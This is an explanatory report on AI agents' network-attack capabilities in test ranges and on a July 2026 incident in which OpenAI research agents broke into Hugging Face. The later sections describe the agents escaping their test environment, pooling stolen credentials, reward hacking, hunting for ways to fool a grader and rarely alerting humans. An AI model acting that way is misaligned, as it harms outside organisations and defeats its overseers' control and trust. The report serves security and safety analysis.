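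A narrower token also doesn't preserve the purpose of a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that small misunderstandings can spread as a delegation chain gets longer if each agent passes on any request that doesn't break a clear rule. It suggests that agents should sometimes stop and question a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context.

A stricter rule would let a message trigger an action only if its source had the authority to request that action. Surapani and colleagues propose roughly this when they say a system should consult both of their graphs before each tool call. The travel agent would then use Leo's rights instead of Rosa's to answer Leo's questions. Entra ID already supports this for agents that act on behalf of a signed-in user. The deployment agent would reject an installation that began with an outsider's email. But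 the company does want some customer emails, such as reports of serious bugs, to lead to changes on the server. Someone with the right to change the server would have to read those emails and make the requests themselves.

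## Test networks: how far AI agents get from one foothold

A map of identities shows which paths are open to an AI agent, but not whether the agent could find and follow one to the end. Researchers test this in a *cyber range*, a simulated company network. They give an agent control of one machine, tell it what to obtain and record how far it gets.

Earlier tests mostly used *capture-the-flag* challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, moved beyond these challenges because they were unrealistic, not very complex and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network. A puzzle usually tests one skill, but an agent in a cyber range, or test network, may have to record a password it finds on one machine and realise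 hours later that it might work on another.

An agent's success on a test network is more informative than a failure, because it proves that the path exists and that this agent can complete it under the test's conditions. An agent may fail only because it had poor tools or ran out of time, and the next model may succeed on the same network.

### The tests of 2025

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a prototype that used language models to attack Game of Active Directory, a practice network with five Windows machines in three domains. The prototype started inside the network, as if an intruder had already gained a foothold, and took over accounts on its own. Happe and Cito concluded that such systems could make security testing available to organisations that can't afford human specialists.

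A companion report on reproducing the results, also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), includes the model's instructions, which were to gather as many accounts as possible and to take extra care when judging from a tool's output whether a login had succeeded. The warning suggests that models had trouble with this. A model that mistakes a failed login for a successful one will plan its next steps from a node it doesn't control.

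In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They modelled one network on the 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax. In that theft, intruders entered two web servers through a known flaw, found unprotected passwords on one of them and used those to copy data from 48 databases. They counted a simulated attack as a success if it obtained at least one important machine or set of data.

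They first tried existing AI systems on ten of the networks, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The systems obtained some data in only two networks. The best of them completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. Singer and colleagues found four main causes of failure:

- The models spent effort on tasks that had nothing to do with the goal.
- They chose a sensible task but carried it out incorrectly.
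- They used unreliable ways of keeping control of machines they had already taken.
- Their working memory filled up with old output, which made long attacks harder.

In Incalmo, the researchers' own system, the language model planned the attack by choosing broad tasks, such as infecting a particular server, and specialised programs carried them out. Other programs recorded the system's findings and kept an attack graph for the model to consult. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system using the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. With Incalmo, even small models succeeded in most of the networks.

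The models of 2025 could therefore often plan a route but couldn't reliably carry it out. All the networks had known flaws, however, so the test didn't show whether a model could get through a network with no known flaws.

### The Last Ones

AISI built its own range, The Last Ones, to simulate an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attacker's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps in nine groups, with credit for each milestone a model reaches. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish.

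In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The average number of steps completed matters as well as the number of finished attempts, because an intruder who stops halfway still controls everything gained so far. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, and its three successes account for 96 of them, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each.

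The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a company that operates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

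### The arithmetic of steps and retries

Small improvements at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long path. Suppose a path has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p*¹⁰. If the agent can start over, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*¹⁰)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per step | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
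|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% becomes more than five times as likely to finish in one attempt. The effect is stronger on a 32-step path. An agent with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish 3 attempts in 10, and one with a 98.4% rate would finish 6 in 10, so a gain of about two percentage points per step could account for the whole difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be partly luck.

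Agents usually don't have to start again after a failure, because they keep the machines they already control and can retry the step that failed. If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on each try and gets up to *r* tries per step, its chance of finishing ten steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ)¹⁰. When *p* is one half, five tries at each step give a 73% chance of finishing, while five complete attempts from the beginning give 0.5%. Both approaches allow at most 50 tries.

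The formula overstates the benefit if a model doesn't know how to do a step. But AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### Zero Energy

The test network The Last Ones had a deliberately weak route for models to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find an attack path in a network whose design had passed a security review.

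Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, helped build the network, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research, and has separate directories for office work, management and research. Its protections include software that monitors each machine for attacks and a dedicated workstation for powerful administrators, which is similar to the separation the tier model requires.

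Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no account in the network's directories. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain and gave them no guidance on how to do it.

| Model, all from OpenAI | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
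| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of the same streak. The twelve successes do rule out a success rate as low as Mythos Preview's in April, when most attempts failed.

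GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy, although it did well on short network-attack tasks. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol had an average success rate of 94% on these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra had 100%. If Zero Energy had been a chain of ten such tasks, Sol would have finished a little over half of its attempts even without retrying any step, so the network must have required something harder.

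According to AISI, the models in the successful runs formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

### How the test conditions limit the result

AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so its results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. By contrast, Singer and colleagues had to leave some of OpenAI's models out of their 2025 tests because the safeguards on the public service prevented those models from carrying out attacks.

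Zero Energy's automatic protection was running, but it also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. A median run of 15 hours would have given such a team time to notice something, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days.

To add defenders to the ten-step calculation, suppose an agent can retry each step until it succeeds or defenders shut it out, and each failed try gets it shut out with probability *d*. Each try then succeeds with probability *p*, gets the agent shut out with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or leaves it free to try again. The agent completes a step with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), and completes all ten with that probability raised to the tenth power.

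| Chance of success per try | Nobody responds | Defenders stop the agent after 1 in 10 failures | Defenders stop the agent after half of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 39% | 2% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 58% |

If nobody responds, both agents eventually finish. Defenders reveal the difference between them by holding back the clumsier agent far more. This simple model ignores the chance that someone notices a successful step, and including it would lower all the figures with defenders. The model still shows why success on a range without defenders is weak evidence of how an agent would do against an alert company. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models.

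Two findings suggest that defenders could still matter a lot. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%, although it had improved in other areas. The defenders' response also mattered when human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water facility quickly isolated the intrusion, while a government organisation failed to act on its alerts. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the testers reached domain-level control at both, but only one had detected and contained the initial intrusion. Having alarms therefore doesn't by itself justify the lower numbers in the table.

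A router setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over the machines that face the outside world, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. This matters less for a company worried about its own AI agents, because such an agent usually starts inside the network and often has an account there, which the models in Zero Energy lacked.

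Some other differences from a real company made the task easier, and some may have made it harder. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was new and had no real users, so it had none of the forgotten group memberships and careless logins that created Priya's path to the whole domain. It also had no cloud directory, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

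These details help explain an apparent disagreement about the models. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Irregular, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because a network can be well designed and still have one protection switched off and some updates missing.

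Finally, AISI told the models to intrude. A range tests whether an agent can complete an attack path, but it doesn't show whether the agent would try to if its task were to answer customers' questions. That requires other evidence, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without being told to.

### Usable edges and new edges

An edge on a map is dangerous only if someone can use it. Phillips and Swiler accounted for this in 1998 by making the attacker's skills an input to their attack graphs. An agent's *usable reach* is what it can obtain by following only the edges it has the skill to use, and this can grow suddenly. Suppose a path has ten edges, all easy except the fourth, which is very difficult. An agent that can't use the fourth edge stops after three, while a slightly better agent can follow all ten, even though the network and everyone's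 permissions haven't changed.

The cost of following a path also matters. Most possible paths go unused, probably in part because skilled intruders have limited time. An agent that can work through a hardened network for $168 could change that. In September 2026, before AISI tested the Astra models, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

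A judgment that an edge is too difficult to worry about can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That change raises the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although it was unclear whether they had started a new one. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

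A model that discovers unknown flaws can also use routes that are missing from an attack graph. Tools such as MulVAL and BloodHound cover only known kinds of weakness. Specialists in attack paths helped to build the Zero Energy network, yet two models found a route through it every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes these as attack paths that the institute did not intentionally place there. The designers had not accounted for the weaknesses involved, but some may already have had fixes, because the network was missing updates. The test therefore doesn't show how many were previously unknown to everyone.

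In the six-node office, the clerk's account could reach only the reporting server after administrators removed the service account's password from that server. Suppose an agent working under the clerk's account discovers a flaw in the finance server's software that lets any machine that can connect to the server take control of it. This adds an edge from the reporting server to the finance server, so the agent can reach the finance server again, but the administrators' map still shows no path there.

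If every machine runs the flawed software, an intruder on one machine can take over any other that machine can contact. The attack graph is then the same as the graph of network connections, so measurements of connectivity, such as those by Zero Networks, are a much better guide to how far an intruder can get.

Defenders can guard against an edge they don't know about by removing the connection it would need. If the reporting server has no reason to contact the finance server, blocking traffic between them stops the agent from using the flaw directly, even if nobody ever discovers it. The block is only as reliable as the equipment that enforces it, as the router in Zero Energy showed.

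## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people publish AI models and datasets. Unlike agents that researchers tell to break into test networks, these had not been told to attack the company. OpenAI had given them security tasks to solve in its own test environment, and hundreds of them ended up working together against Hugging Face's production systems.

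OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of the intrusion. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, far too few to read them all, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes, some of which they caught late, so their counts of the agents' motives are rough.

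### What the agents started with

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. Each requires an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI gave each agent an isolated workspace and access to an internal service for downloading software packages. Many agents used the same credential for that service.

The intrusion followed earlier warnings. On 26 June, agents in an earlier run turned the shared credential into administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and stopped giving new agents the shared credential. It restarted the tests on 7 July with a fresh copy of the service, which all the agents could still use.

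From 8 July, agents got outside the test environment and shared what they found with one another.

The tests measure the most a model can do, so the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

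### From user accounts to clusters

A *cluster* is a group of machines that one control system manages together. The agents' holdings at Hugging Face grew as follows:

| When | What the agents gained | Where it led |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 14 user credentials that were exposed in a public dataset | Those users' accounts, with the right to upload data |
| 11 July | Control of production workers, the machines that process datasets (41 in the end) | The credentials that the workers held |
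| Night of 11 July | A worker's service account | A stored secret for the tool that manages access to clusters |
| 12 July | Administrator-level access to clusters | The production credentials stored there |
| 11–13 July | Credentials for the private network, cloud services, source code and staff messaging | Four private code repositories and other internal data |

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

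The agents needed flaws in Hugging Face's software to get from the user accounts to the workers. After that, they mostly used existing access. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* concludes that nearly all the steps relied on credentials the systems were built to accept or on permissions they had already granted. For example, a storage program was allowed to start programs anywhere in its cluster, and agents that obtained its identity used that permission to take over machines. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts twelve steps in the escalation, ten of which consisted of reading something, such as a stored credential. Delinea sells identity-security products, but its count is consistent with the other accounts.

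The agents moved from one cluster to others partly by using a credential that worked in more than one of them. They found it by reading the secrets stored in the first cluster, one of which held 136 keys. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents gained control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes this slightly differently, as administrator-level access to one cluster and a powerful program running in another. The shared credential was a choke point because, with a separate credential for each cluster, the agents would have had to find another route.

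The agents used little of this access. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to the security tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. An intruder with different aims could have done far more damage with the same access.

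### Branches that stopped

Some branches led no further. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol gained control of a different worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine underneath it. These let the agent look up that machine and the worker's own program, but the system denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets.

The permissions worked as intended here, but they blocked only one edge. According to trackr.live, the intruders used the same kind of machine identity to request credentials for other services, some of which had wider rights. The machine had no direct edge to the stored secrets, but it had an edge to identities through which agents could reach them. A defender who tested only the direct request would have wrongly concluded that the secrets were out of reach.

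In another branch of the intrusion, agents changed a private code repository on 13 July and submitted a draft change, which set off an automatic process. The change never reached a release. trackr.live credits a rule that blocked harmful edits to the build scripts when the scripts were about to run. The rule worked even though the change came from an identity with permission to submit it, so this kind of protection still works after an intruder has obtained a valid credential.

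Most of the agents' actions "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face's own account, which skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from the preparations and the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents first took over workers. The agents dropped routes that failed, returned to earlier leads and tried again.

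As on the test networks, the agents could retry, so a high failure rate hindered them much less. Failed attempts can expose an intruder, but here they also obscured the successful path. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's detection system linked the events but did not raise their severity or call anyone in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents moved between clusters over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

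OpenAI took even longer to connect the events. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that had turned up in an investigation of OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the intrusion.

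### Pooled credentials

About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it, although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Given that intent, a reviewer would naturally have asked what one agent could reach, rather than what the agents could reach together. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent needed only permission to install packages to take part. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential a few days earlier, but agents could still communicate through a service they shared.

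Credentials spread quickly on the board. The agent that found the 14 user credentials posted them there. Other agents obtained and posted a production credential, which another agent used to recover credentials for cloud storage. Because another agent had already broken in, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent needed only a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

Pooling gives each agent at least everything that any of them could have reached alone. When a step has several conditions, as with the backup and its key, the agents together may also reach things that none could have reached separately.

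Hugging Face's code repositories had a safeguard of this kind. Some of the data was available only to someone with both a credential and a connection to the company's private network. Requiring both helps much less if an intruder can find the means to get both in the same place. The agents took credentials for both from the systems they had compromised, then used them to connect an outside machine to the network.

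The take-grant model's conspiracy results measure how many parties must cooperate before a right can spread, on the reasonable assumption that accomplices are hard to find, but these agents had hundreds. Some helped others at the expense of their own tasks by running what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments", which could crash their own workspaces but let other agents learn from the result. The volunteers were usually agents with little time left, and others sometimes pressed them to go through with it. An access system that is safe only because several parties would have to cooperate offers little protection against agents like these.

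Agents could also use access left behind by earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. They then gained control of a cluster at OpenAI itself. This played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it shows that stopping an agent does not remove the credentials it has left behind.

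### Why access helps with almost any goal

An agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious need for control of another company's machines. A general argument in AI safety, known as *instrumental convergence*, holds that very different goals can give an agent reasons to seek the same things. Access is one of them, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Most goals require information, computing power or the ability to change something.
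2. Credentials and administrator rights provide all of these.
3. Having more access rarely makes a goal harder to achieve, since an agent can ignore what it doesn't need.

An agent that plans well may therefore seek access whatever its goal is, without valuing access for its own sake.

The argument is stronger when the agent doesn't know where to look. Suppose an agent needs a file that is equally likely to be on any of 200 machines. If it can reach 4 of them, it has a 2% chance of being able to reach the file, and gaining control of a cluster of 150 raises that chance to 75%. The calculation is the same whether the file contains test answers or medical research.

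Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. The model classified 66 as having a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials and 44 as exploring opportunistically, with some agents in both groups. Agents often had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful there. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

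Similar behaviour had appeared in training, on tasks unrelated to security. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the online files it needed, so it tried and failed to get internet access through the package service. A few days later, another agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a protein database.

But the argument explains only why access would be useful, not why an agent would take it. Getting access takes time and may break rules, and a person who can't open a file usually asks for help or gives up. An agent that can finish its task with what it already has gains little by looking for more access.

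The tasks that agents discussed on the message board support this last point. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and many of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most agents seem to have started looking for other routes when the intended one was blocked.

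### Cheating, persistence and a mistaken theory

OpenAI mainly blames *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed its clock. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

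This explains why the agents went outside the task and had some skill at it, but not why they risked their own results to help others. An agent acting only for its own reward would have kept its workspace intact. OpenAI attributes the collaboration partly to training in which agents learned to work together through an official tool. The evidence also comes only from OpenAI's own records. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and the outside investigation did not cover training.

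OpenAI's second explanation is persistence. The research model rarely gave up, and agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they were allowed to do. Persistence explains how the agents got through thousands of failures, but it does little to explain why they took the course they did, because a persistent agent could equally have kept working on the intended solution or reported that the task was impossible.

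According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also had a mistaken theory about how the test worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the text, though OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents looked for ways to fool this grader and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would contain clues about it.

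The companies and the outside investigators differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader mattered more, since many agents already believed their tasks had no solution. In their sample, about 60% of agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives overlap a lot, because a record of an earlier attempt could help with either.

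The mistaken theory explains why agents that already had the answers kept going and why they chose Hugging Face, but not why they thought it was acceptable to break in to find out. Many recognised that this was outside the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be deceptive. In the transcripts they had, the investigators found no agent that alerted a human and only between three and six that considered it.

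False beliefs also make it hard to predict what an agent will want to reach. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems controlled the programs they had to attack, and searched for a connection but found none. Hugging Face could not have predicted this motive by listing its valuable assets, because the agents wanted something it didn't have.

### Old weaknesses and unknown flaws

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques mundane and argues that only the intruder's speed and autonomy were new. Hugging Face likewise thinks that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses, which included overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. On this view, defenders still need the usual narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

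The steps after the first worker support this view. A map like BloodHound's, extended to Hugging Face's clusters, could have shown in advance that a worker's service account gave access to a secret, which gave access to the clusters.

One of SANS Internet Storm Center's reasons for calm now looks weak, however. Writing while OpenAI was still investigating, it noted that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's later figures imply that models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once. Solving a task once in many attempts is much easier than solving it reliably, but agents that can retry and share their discoveries may need only one success.

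In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concludes that the best models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. If he is right, permissions no longer limit what such an agent can reach, because it can also use flaws that nobody has listed. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through previously unknown flaws, so even a perfect map of their permissions would not have shown the escape route.

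The incident can't fully establish Willison's claim, because we know only which flaws the agents found, not how many they missed. Permissions also still mattered, since one agent took over a worker but could go no further with that machine's credentials. The agents used unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI and into the workers, but Hugging Face's permissions largely determined how far they could get from each worker. If its service accounts had been unable to read secrets or start programs across a cluster, the same flaws would probably have given the agents much less access.

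Speed and persistence can also change the outcome even when each step is familiar. Hundreds of agents are much more likely to find a badly protected secret that a human intruder would probably overlook. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. It therefore matters how often agents try to use open paths.

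### How often agents take an open path

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part, which would be 3.5% if the total was 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

Neither figure is a general rate. Most of the agents counted in the lower figure may never have found the board, so they had no easy path to take or refuse. Most of those counted in the higher figure had been looking for ways to cheat before the attack began. Still, the gap suggests that few agents held back once others had shown them a way in. A low rate among agents working alone could therefore rise sharply if one finds a path and tells the rest.

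The agents also lacked the safeguards that surround OpenAI's public products. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with those products' instructions and software, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also tried having a second model review risky actions before they were carried out, and found that this would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from the company responsible, on an incident it already understood. Even if a hundredfold reduction brought the attack rate from 3.5% down to 0.035%, 350 out of a million agents in the same situation would still attack.
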